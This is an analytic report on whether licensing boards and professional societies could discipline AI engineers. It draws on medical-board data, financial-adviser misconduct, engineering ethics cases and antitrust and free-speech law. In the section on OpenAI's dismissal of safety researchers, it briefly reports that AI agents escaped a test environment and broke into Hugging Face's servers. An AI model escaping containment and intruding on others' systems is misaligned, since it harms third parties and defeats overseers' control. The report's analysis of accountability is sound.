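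Seven years in prison is a far heavier punishment than a revoked licence, but such a sentence doesn't settle whether licensing boards are necessary. Boeing's 737 MAX is a better test, because the central mistake there was a bad design. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A faulty reading from a single sensor could trigger the software.

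Prosecutors charged one Boeing employee, the pilot Mark Forkner, with deceiving the aviation regulator about the software, and a jury acquitted him. The Securities and Exchange Commission made the former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pay $1 million for misleading investors. Both cases were about what the men had said. As far as is publicly known, nobody faced a personal penalty for letting the software depend on one sensor. A licensing board could have asked whether a competent engineer would have approved that design, much as Missouri's board did with the rods.

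Releasing the companion chatbot with half its self-harm tests unfinished looks more like Boeing's case than Volkswagen's, because it would be careless but not fraudulent unless somebody lied about the tests. Admittedly, regulators did more for passengers' safety by grounding the 737 MAX within days of the second crash than any disciplinary hearing could have.

### How often medical boards act

Engineering boards publish few comparable statistics, but American medical boards must report their disciplinary actions to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank. The database also records malpractice payments and restrictions that hospitals place on doctors.

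In *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, Oshel and Steinbrook counted decisions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations, suspensions and restrictions, but not probation. The boards took 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year, down from 0.92 in 2019-2021. If a board disciplined AI engineers at the same rate, a company with 5,000 engineers could expect about four serious actions a year.

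Michigan Medicine's *For Doctors Behaving Badly, Punishments Vary by State* gives an older academic estimate of 3.75 disciplinary actions per 1,000 doctors, including 1.15 serious ones. The older and newer estimates use different methods, so the difference between them does not show a decline.

The rate of disciplinary action against doctors varies widely by state. Ohio's board took 1.82 serious actions per 1,000 doctors, while neighbouring Indiana's took 0.17. Pennsylvania's main board, with almost 56,000 doctors, reported none in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook attribute the differences to the boards, since there is no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are eleven times worse than Indiana's. This explanation is very plausible for a gap this large, but they wrote the ranking for Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter boards, and they did not measure how good the doctors were. They also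 could not tell how much the pandemic had reduced complaints or slowed the boards.

Medical boards often discipline doctors for poor work. *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* examined 3,128 proceedings in the five most populous states. Negligence was the most common category, at 28.7% of the offences, and bad record-keeping made up 14.9%. The study covers only cases that ended in board action, so it cannot show how much negligence the boards missed.

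Medical boards probably missed many doctors they should have disciplined. By the end of 2023, 9,837 doctors had five or more malpractice payments on record, and medical boards had never taken any action against 75% of them, not even a reprimand. David Studdert, who led a separate study of doctors' careers, said that over 90% of those with five or more paid claims had continued to practise (Claims Journal, *Doctors Repeatedly Accused of Malpractice Often Quit or Start Practicing Alone*, 2019).

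Repeated malpractice payments are not just bad luck. One paid claim roughly quadruples the chance of another, according to Northwestern University's *Physicians with even one paid malpractice claim are far likelier to have more paid claims* (2023). A single payment does not prove that a doctor was negligent, because insurers sometimes settle weak claims and some specialties attract far more lawsuits than others. In *Medical Malpractice and Physician Discipline*, Hyman, Rahmati and Black (2021) studied almost 90,000 Illinois doctors over 27 years and found that the 2.37% with two or more paid claims accounted for 53% of all paid claims. Doctors with paid claims were more likely to face discipline later, so the board did not completely ignore the problem. The study covers only Illinois and ends in 2016.

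Medical boards often took no action even when a doctor's own colleagues had already done so. Hospitals and similar organisations had restricted 17,054 doctors for more than 30 days, and boards had taken action of any kind against only 51.8% of them. Boards had acted against 54.1% of the 933 doctors whom their peers considered an immediate threat to health or safety.

Part of the explanation is that, in 2023, 32 boards had not signed up any doctors for the data bank's alerts. These cost $2.50 per doctor per year and notify a board within a day whenever a new report arrives.

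### Doctors who get into trouble again

Nobody knows precisely how many disciplined doctors reoffend. Washington State's medical commission studied 975 doctors and physician assistants it had disciplined between 2008 and 2020. It disciplined 66 of them (6.8%) again, according to *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022).

The study may undercount repeat offenders, because somebody who first got into trouble in 2019 had barely a year to do so again before it ended, and the commission could count only the people it caught. Estimates of repeat offending are higher, at around 20%, for doctors who have received severe sanctions.

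Almost half of the repeat discipline in Washington was for violating an earlier order. In 2017 the commission began assigning each disciplined clinician a compliance officer, who explains the order and checks in regularly. A board that ordered an AI engineer to have her next three releases reviewed would likewise need someone to check that she complied.

North Carolina's board tried to study repeat offending in opioid prescribing but found its records too inconsistent to support firm conclusions, according to *Addressing Recidivism* (2022).

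### The same test for a frontier model

Suppose a company finishes its safety tests on a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence. A week before launch, a product team removes a filter because it slows the model's answers, and nobody repeats the tests. As with the split rods in Kansas City, the change seems minor and convenient, but the approval on file is for a different design. People are harmed, and a licensing board tries to determine who is responsible.

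The board could probably trace the decision easily if it could get the company's records. Software companies typically log who changed what and when, in more detail than a 1970s engineering office could. Investigators could also run the model with and without the filter and compare the answers, much as the federal engineers tested copies of the joints. If an AI agent made the change, the agent would be listed in the log, and the board would have to look for the person who was supposed to be supervising it.

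An AI release would have no engineer's seal, however. Some companies say who makes the final decision. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy gave it to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". But a company can rewrite its policy, and a person who signs off under it does not become legally responsible for everything in the release, whereas Gillum became legally responsible for the design when he sealed the drawings. If the product manager said that the safety team had approved the model, the team could truthfully reply that it had approved a different model.

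A board would also have a weaker written standard to apply. In Kansas City, investigators could compare the joint with a building code that the engineers had not written, and they found that it had 31% of the required strength. The nearest equivalent for a frontier model is the developer's own safety framework, which SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow. A board could therefore find that the team broke the company's rules by skipping the tests, but it would find it much harder to show that the rules were too lax.

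Finally, the board would have no licence to revoke because, unlike Gillum, the product manager who removed the filter does not need one to work. If her company fired her over it, she could immediately start work at a competitor.

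## Whether the threat of discipline changes conduct

If the product manager who removed the filter had held a licence, a board could have revoked it and kept her from doing the same thing at a competitor. Fear of losing it might also have made her repeat the tests. An engineer on her team, worried about his own licence, might have refused to make the change. A disciplinary system can have one of these effects without the others. A board might, for instance, remove hundreds of people who have already caused harm and still deter hardly anybody. Researchers have barely studied any of this among AI developers, so most of the evidence comes from other occupations.

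### Showing developers a code of ethics

ACM intends its code of ethics to guide members' decisions, whether or not it punishes anyone. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. For each of 11 awkward situations, participants then chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

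The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, for students or professionals. In the situation that resembled Volkswagen's emissions fraud, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write software that evaded a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

Knowing about Volkswagen seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the real case would write the software, while 12 of the other 44 would. The researchers could not randomly assign who had heard of the scandal, so perhaps students who follow the news are just more cautious. But if stories about real cases do influence developers, ACM is missing an opportunity by keeping most of its disciplinary results private.

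The experiment was small enough to miss a modest effect, and it measured only what people said they would do. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, which could have hidden some of the code's influence. However, in a later experiment, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Codes of ethics in IT*, randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of ACM's 2018 code or not, and also detected no difference between the two groups' answers. They suggest that more active teaching might work better.

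*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) concluded from the first experiment that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". That is too strong a conclusion from one questionnaire. Earlier experiments in other occupations had mixed results, and in several, people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code. More importantly, nobody in either ACM experiment risked anything by ignoring the code. Reading the code probably changes very little, but the experiments cannot show what would happen if ACM regularly expelled people for breaking it.

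### Chemical companies that graded themselves

In October 1989 the chemical industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that was more demanding than a code on a website and that every member had to join. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry, down from 30% a decade earlier. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, assessed its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive.

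The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one for doing so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox checked whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

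Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. They may have joined partly for protection, since a company that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it took safety seriously. King and Lenox found no sign that joining led companies to pollute less. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, so it does not show that joining made companies worse.

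The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully have told the public that pollution was falling under Responsible Care. Only the comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably didn't cause the decline. AI companies that publish their own safety frameworks and report on their own compliance could easily create the same impression that their frameworks are working.

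The study covers only emissions, and members may have improved in other ways, such as planning for emergencies. They may also have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. By the time Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) covered the research, the industry could reply that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification. These changes answer some of the criticism, but they are also something of an admission that letting companies assess themselves had not been good enough.

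America's nuclear power companies had more success with their own organisation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who found that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its assessments of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. There are only a few leading AI companies, as there were few nuclear operators, so an AI institute could watch its members closely. But government regulation limited competition among the nuclear companies, whereas AI companies compete intensely and have no regulator that could shut down a model as quickly as the nuclear regulator could shut down a reactor.

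### Anaesthesiologists and executions

In 2010 an American certification board threatened its doctors with a penalty that could end most of their careers if they did work that was legal and that state governments wanted done. This makes the case the closest parallel to a profession refusing a particular use of its skills.

Most American executions are by lethal injection, and some states had recruited anaesthesiologists to help. The American Medical Association had opposed doctors' involvement for decades. The American Board of Anesthesiology made the association's position part of its certification standards from 15 February 2010, according to the board's *Capital Punishment*. An anaesthesiologist who took part in an execution could therefore lose certification, which most hospitals require, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. The board's secretary, Mark Rockoff, said its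 leaders believed that "we are healers, not executioners". Stein's *Doctors' association draws line on lethal injections* reported that no other medical body had threatened so harsh a punishment for taking part in executions, and that about half of the 35 states that performed them required a doctor.

Stephen Smith, the president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists, told Missourinet (2010) that anaesthesiologists should stay out of executions, but he objected to punishing somebody for a legal procedure. Two ethicists argued that withdrawing certification went too far, according to the Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011). They thought that private groups such as the American Medical Association could still censure or expel members, but not that doctors should lose their livelihoods for taking part.

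Amnesty International USA welcomed a policy with "teeth" but predicted that it would have little effect on executions, because states could stop using anaesthesiologists or change their procedures. The prediction was roughly right. States executed 46 people in 2010 and 43 in 2011. They could use paramedics, nurses or other doctors, over whom the board had no power. Many states also kept the names of their execution teams secret, so the board would have struggled to identify anyone to punish. The board does not appear to have revoked any certificates under the rule.

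The rule may still have deterred some anaesthesiologists, but nobody can say how many, partly because most of them presumably did not want to take part anyway.

If the rule did keep skilled people away, prisoners may have suffered as a result. In Oklahoma in April 2014, a paramedic and a doctor spent most of an hour looking for a usable vein in Clayton Lockett, a prisoner. The line they put in his groin failed, and he died 43 minutes after the execution began. An experienced anaesthesiologist would have had a better chance of placing the line correctly. Something similar could happen with AI if the engineers who care most about safety refuse to work on a dangerous product and the company finishes it without them.

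Refusal had a much bigger effect in California, four years before the board's rule. In February 2006 a federal judge told the state to change the drugs it planned to use on Michael Morales or have somebody trained in anaesthesia present to make sure he was unconscious. The state found two anaesthesiologists, but they withdrew hours before the execution when they learned they might have to intervene if he woke up, so the state called it off. California has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium also contributed to that.

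They had no certificate at risk at the time, so their own ethics probably mattered more than fear of punishment. They could stop the execution because the plan the state had chosen required their participation. The engineer testing the companion chatbot would have that kind of power only if the law required her approval.

### Where financial advisers go after misconduct

Discipline can protect the public without deterring anyone if it removes people who would otherwise cause more harm. The best data on this come from finance. American brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that Congress has authorized to police them. Its public website, BrokerCheck, lists every broker's past jobs, customer complaints and punishments.

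*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counted only the more serious kinds of record as misconduct, such as criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had at least one.

Employers punished misconduct fairly often. In the year after their misconduct came to light, 48% of advisers left their firm, compared with 19% of advisers with a clean year. But 44% of those who left after misconduct had another job in the industry within a year, not much lower than the 52% for those who left without misconduct.

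| What advisers did in the following year | After misconduct | With no misconduct that year |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed at the same firm | 52% | 81% |
| Moved to another firm in the industry | 21% | 10% |
| Left the industry | 27% | 9% |

Nearly three-quarters of financial advisers who committed misconduct were still working as advisers a year later. Many committed misconduct again, as some disciplined doctors do. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and the pattern held among advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year.

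FINRA itself suspended or barred only roughly 700 advisers in 2015, whereas the average rate of misconduct implies that around 4,000 acquire a new record each year. Some of those 4,000 probably didn't deserve a ban, but most of the punishment clearly came from employers, who can't stop anyone from working elsewhere.

*The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru 2019) reports that financial advisers with misconduct records tended to move to firms that already employed more people with such records and were less likely to fire them for further misconduct.

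These firms survive even though any customer can look up an adviser's record in a few minutes. Egan and colleagues think many customers do not know the records exist or cannot interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with more elderly people and fewer graduates. This suggests, but does not prove, that dishonest firms choose such customers deliberately.

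The same would probably happen with a public register of disciplined AI engineers, because few users of a companion chatbot would look up who built it. The register would have to reach people who do check, such as insurers and regulators. FINRA's records have been useful in that way. After the research began to circulate, several regulators prioritized inspections of firms that hire repeat offenders.

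Leaving punishment to employers also produced unfair results. After misconduct, 55% of women lost or left their jobs, compared with 46% of men, even though the women's misconduct tended to cost their firms less. At firms with no female executives, women were 32 percentage points more likely than men to lose their jobs. An independent board could be biased too, but if it published its reasons, outsiders might notice the bias.

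Finance may be unusually tolerant of misconduct. Hamdi, Kalda and Pal compared workers in different sectors who had lost their jobs over misconduct. In finance, these workers tended to move to employers with more fraud complaints, but they found no such pattern in any other sector. A disciplined AI engineer might therefore have more trouble finding work than a disciplined broker. But AI companies badly need experienced people, and a start-up with six months of funding left may not look closely at an applicant's disciplinary record.

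The advisers' records also show misconduct only when someone was caught. If fear of a permanent public record kept thousands of others honest, the data would show them only as advisers with no misconduct.

### The three BART engineers

Sharma expects a licence to protect engineers who refuse to do unsafe work. Most of the evidence on this comes from individual cases, many of which ended badly for the engineers. McNamara and colleagues mention that some software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the emissions software, but complained only to managers, never to the authorities.

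Three engineers went further in the early 1970s, when Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) was building a railway near San Francisco whose trains would drive themselves. Holger Hjortsvang, Max Blankenzee and Robert Bruder believed that their managers were mishandling the development of the automatic control system. When they could not get the managers' attention, they took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board. Hjortsvang later told Friedlander, who covered the project for IEEE's magazine, that this was a last resort and that the worst outcome would have been for Helix to go public.

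Helix did go public. In late February 1972 the board heard the criticisms at an open meeting and backed the managers by ten votes to two, according to the Online Ethics Center, which notes that one source puts the vote at eight to two. The managers then worked out who had complained. In early March they told the three engineers to resign or be fired. The engineers refused, and BART fired them without giving written reasons. Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty.

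That October, three weeks after the railway opened, a faulty component in the control system made a train speed up when it should have slowed down. The train ran off the end of the track at Fremont station and injured several people. The accident made the engineers' worries about the control system very hard to dismiss, though it did not prove them right about everything.

The engineers sued for $885,000. In January 1975 IEEE, which was not a party to the case, submitted a brief arguing that engineers have a professional duty to protect the public. It asked the court to treat this duty as an implied part of their employment contracts, so that an employer who fired an engineer for protecting the public would be breaking the contract. The engineers settled before the trial, reportedly for a total of about $75,000, so no judge ruled on IEEE's argument. In 1978 IEEE gave all three engineers an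 award for service in the public interest.

IEEE deserves credit for taking the engineers' side against a large employer. Its brief may have helped them get a settlement, although the accident surely helped more. But the brief came almost three years after they lost their jobs, and IEEE had no power to get those jobs back.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give very different reasons for the firings, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

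OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

The researchers say the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Part of the dispute concerns METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. Korbak wrote that the company had fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems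 can still be monitored. The three researchers wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. They also said they feared that the dismissals had discouraged their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, because OpenAI has most of the documents that would settle the question. A researcher with good motives can still share something that a company is entitled to keep secret, and a company can use a real but minor breach as an excuse to remove critics.

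Chan's report mentions no response from ACM, IEEE or any other professional society. It appeared on the day of OpenAI's announcement, so even a fast-moving society would hardly have had time to respond. ACM would also struggle to decide what to say, because both sides could quote its code of ethics. Under the code, members should report signs of risk, but they should also keep confidential information secret unless it is evidence that somebody has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself. To apply the exception, ACM would need to know what the researchers had shared.

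A society could probably do more for engineers before they lose their jobs. The engineer with the unfinished self-harm tests has to decide by Friday whether to approve the companion chatbot. It would help if she could call someone on Thursday who knew the code of ethics and some employment law, and show her manager a written opinion the next morning. IEEE opened an ethics hotline in 1996 but closed it within about a year.

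## Legal limits on professional discipline

Members of a computing society could agree not to release chatbots too early, and the society could expel anyone who broke the agreement. Part of this plan might be illegal in the United States because many members work for competing companies, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products can violate antitrust law.

The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Read literally, it would outlaw almost every contract, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal and judge the rest by the "rule of reason". Under this rule, judges ask only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, not whether it serves some other good purpose.

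### A safety argument that failed

The National Society of Professional Engineers, which now wants AI engineers to meet licensed engineers' standards, banned competitive bidding in July 1964. Its members could not quote a price to a client who was still comparing engineers, and they had to withdraw if the client insisted.

The government sued in 1972. The society replied that safe, economical designs take a lot of expensive work, and that engineers who had to compete on price would skimp on it and endanger the public.

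In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the society's ban on competitive bidding without deciding whether bidding made buildings less safe. The trial court had made no finding on that question, and the justices held that none was necessary because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. They accepted that competition might lead some suppliers to sell defective products. But cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception to the Sherman Act for dangerous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

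Engineers could still refuse to bid if they made the decision individually. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, told fellow engineers that the ruling did not require anyone to bid and only stopped the society from prohibiting bids. The justices also said that ethical rules could be lawful if they regulated and promoted competition, and they noted that courts had upheld some safety-related limits on how companies market products.

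A court order also barred the society from publishing any official opinion that stated or implied that competitive bidding was unethical, although it could still lobby the government.

The head of an AI company may delay a release because she thinks the industry is moving too fast. But a society that organised the same delay among her competitors could not defend it by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, even if that is true.

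### When volunteers misuse a society's name

A society can also break antitrust law without meaning to. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes safety codes, and 46 states had adopted its boiler code by the early 1980s. Volunteers from industry did much of the interpreting.

McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In early 1971 a smaller competitor, Hydrolevel, won over one of its important customers with a device that had a short time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for the part of the code covering these devices. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped write it. In his reply, on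 ASME stationery, he condemned time delays, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

ASME later investigated and commended James for his "forthright manner", unaware that he had helped draft the letter. Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law even if its volunteers had acted only to benefit their own employers. Customers had trusted the volunteers' letter because it came from ASME. The justices also worried that a more lenient rule would encourage societies to know as little as possible about what their volunteers were doing. Losing such a case is expensive because antitrust damages are tripled.

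A society that set safety tests for chatbots would need volunteers with expertise in the technology, and many of those experts work for a few large labs. If a volunteer from one of these labs ruled that a start-up's tests did not count, the society could be held liable for the decision. The society could bar volunteers from cases that involve their employer's competitors, but that might exclude most of the experts.

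### Dentists who banned their competitors

State licensing boards may have more protection from antitrust claims than private societies do, because the Sherman Act does not apply to states when they act as governments. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that immunity in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015).

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, elected by other dentists. By 2003, non-dentists in the state had begun whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists and their suppliers to stop, and in many of them it warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, although state law did not define teeth whitening as dentistry. The board also suggested that shopping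 malls evict the whitening kiosks, and the non-dentists left the market.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rejected the board's safety argument, citing plenty of evidence that the procedure was safe. The justices then held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor from outside the market must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them, and merely having that power is not enough. Fraser's *Opinion analysis* called the decision a setback for "an increasingly common form of regulation".

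A state AI board run by engineers from the biggest labs could easily repeat the dentists' mistake, for instance by declaring that small developers of open models were practising without a licence. A federal board, which Sharma prefers, would mostly avoid the problem if it were part of the government.

The ruling threatens ordinary discipline much less. FTC staff advised later in 2015 that action against a single licence holder usually affects competition very little. A board could therefore still revoke the licence of an engineer who approved a dangerous design, as Missouri's board did after the Hyatt Regency collapse.

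### Two rules about releasing chatbots

Suppose a computing society considers two new rules, both invented here:

> 1. A member must not release a companion chatbot until it has passed the society's published self-harm test.
> 2. A member must not release a more capable companion chatbot before 1 January 2028.

The first rule has a decent chance of surviving a court challenge. Companies could still compete to pass the test quickly and to sell a better or cheaper product, and customers would learn something useful about what they were buying. A court would probably want to know who wrote the test and whether a small company could afford to take it. If employees of one lab had designed the test around their own product, the case would begin to resemble Hydrolevel's.

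A 2004 federal law would help a little. If an organisation develops standards through an open process and notifies the government, the law limits its liability to actual damages instead of triple damages. But the law was written for developing standards, and may not protect a society that expels people for ignoring a standard.

The second rule is much harder to defend because it forbids the release of even a chatbot that has passed every test. Its only justification is that competing to release sooner is dangerous, and the engineers made almost the same argument about competing on price. Judges might well treat the rule as automatically illegal, since competitors would be agreeing not to sell something.

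Agreeing on dates can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, partly by agreeing on when to install them. The companies settled without admitting to the conspiracy.

The society could lawfully get some of the delay it wanted. If it takes three months to find out how lonely users fare in long conversations with a chatbot, the first rule could require a three-month trial. Each company's three months would start when its product was ready, so a company that was ahead would stay ahead.

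European law gives professional bodies somewhat more freedom to set rules. In the 2002 *Wouters* case, the EU's highest court let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The ban restricted competition, but the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. The court has since said that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose purpose is to restrict competition, so a shared release date would probably be legally risky in Europe too.

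Courts might allow ACM more leeway than these cases suggest, because it reaches so few developers that its rules could hardly affect the market. A judge would be concerned, however, if ACM became powerful enough to slow a release.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that an illegal agreement to slow down will make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

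The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to a "shortcut" that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government to regulate AI. This concession is sensible because the courts have protected joint lobbying since 1961.

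The plaintiffs will mainly struggle to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives publicly praised the same idea on the same day, which is some evidence, but agreeing with an essay doesn't amount to promising to delay a product. Even a weak lawsuit may still frighten a professional society, because its ethics committee might publish something very similar to a July statement that the complaint also relies on. In that statement, senior employees of several labs asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

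Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies then asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's phrase meant that the exemption would protect the leading companies from new competitors. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were sincere, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

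The case for helping companies cooperate on testing is stronger. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together or sharing information about dangers, even when this would clearly do good. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than people assume. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether such cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

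Guidance would probably be enough to make the first invented rule safe. The second would need an Act of Congress. Congress has exempted farm cooperatives and parts of the insurance business from antitrust law. A 1986 law on medical discipline is a more modest model. It protects hospitals and doctors from damages when they discipline a doctor, provided they looked into the facts, gave the doctor a fair hearing and reasonably believed they were improving care. Congress could give AI disciplinary panels the same protection without allowing agreements among the companies.

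### What a licensing board may punish people for saying

A private society can expel members for their opinions without breaching the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. Licensing boards are part of the government, and courts have become stricter in applying the amendment to them.

Mats Järlström had an engineering degree from Sweden but no Oregon engineering licence. After a red-light camera in Beaverton, Oregon, caught his wife in 2013, he worked out that the standard formula for timing yellow lights did not give drivers enough time to slow down and turn. He told journalists and the state engineering board, which fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence and objected to his calling himself an engineer. He sued, and the state conceded that it had violated his rights. In December 2018 a federal judge confirmed that he could discuss traffic lights in public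 and struck down the state's restriction on the title "engineer". The Institute of Transportation Engineers has since revised its guidance along the lines he suggested.

An AI board could make the same mistake with a member of the public who tests a companion chatbot at home and posts the alarming results. A licensing law that applied only to people who build or approve commercial products would not cover such critics.

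The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) protects licence holders too. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talked to her clients, challenged a state law that banned "conversion therapy" for minors. The law allowed her to support a young client who was exploring a new gender identity, but she could have lost her licence for trying to help a client change it.

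The justices ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one on 31 March. They held that the law must pass "strict scrutiny" because it allowed one point of view and banned the other. Under that test, the state has to prove that the restriction is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Colorado argued that states had always licensed medicine. The majority answered that licensing laws had traditionally dealt with qualifications, not opinions. It said malpractice suits were different because a patient has to prove that bad care caused an injury, whereas Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anybody.

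The case went back to a lower court, which must apply the stricter test. Two justices said a law neutral between viewpoints would raise a "more difficult question", according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues the decision "dramatically shrinks" the power of professions and governments to limit by law what professionals say. A critic on SCOTUSblog asked whether a state could still forbid therapists from advising patients to commit suicide, and thought such a ban might survive because the state has such a strong reason to prevent suicide.

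The decision should still allow most professional discipline in AI. Releasing a chatbot with half its self-harm tests unfinished is conduct, so a board could punish an engineer for it whatever her beliefs, but it could not punish her for writing that fears about AI are exaggerated.

Discipline would be harder to defend in two cases. An engineer who posts a model online for anyone to download might claim to be publishing, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. And a rule about what a chatbot may tell its users would restrict speech if chatbot output counts as speech, which the courts have not settled. A board could more easily defend a rule that required tests without restricting the chatbot's opinions.

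### Fair hearings and the risk of libel

American licensing boards must give a licence holder notice and a fair hearing before permanently revoking the licence, because it is a kind of property. Private bodies have more freedom. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against Donald Austin, a neurosurgeon whose professional association had suspended him for six months over his testimony in a malpractice case, because he could practise without being a member and the association had given him a hearing. Courts in some states, including California, hold private bodies to stricter standards when their decisions can end a career.

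English courts also check that a body has followed its own rules. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a guild fined a fairground trader for "unfair competition" after a dispute over a pitch, then expelled him when he would not pay. The Court of Appeal sided with him because nothing he had done could reasonably count as unfair competition. A society that expelled a chief executive for "irresponsible innovation" would invite the same challenge. It would be safer with specific rules and a panel whose members had not already given their views on the case. Paul Nurse has publicly condemned Grok's images, and as president he would appoint the investigator, so Musk's lawyers would have an obvious complaint of bias.

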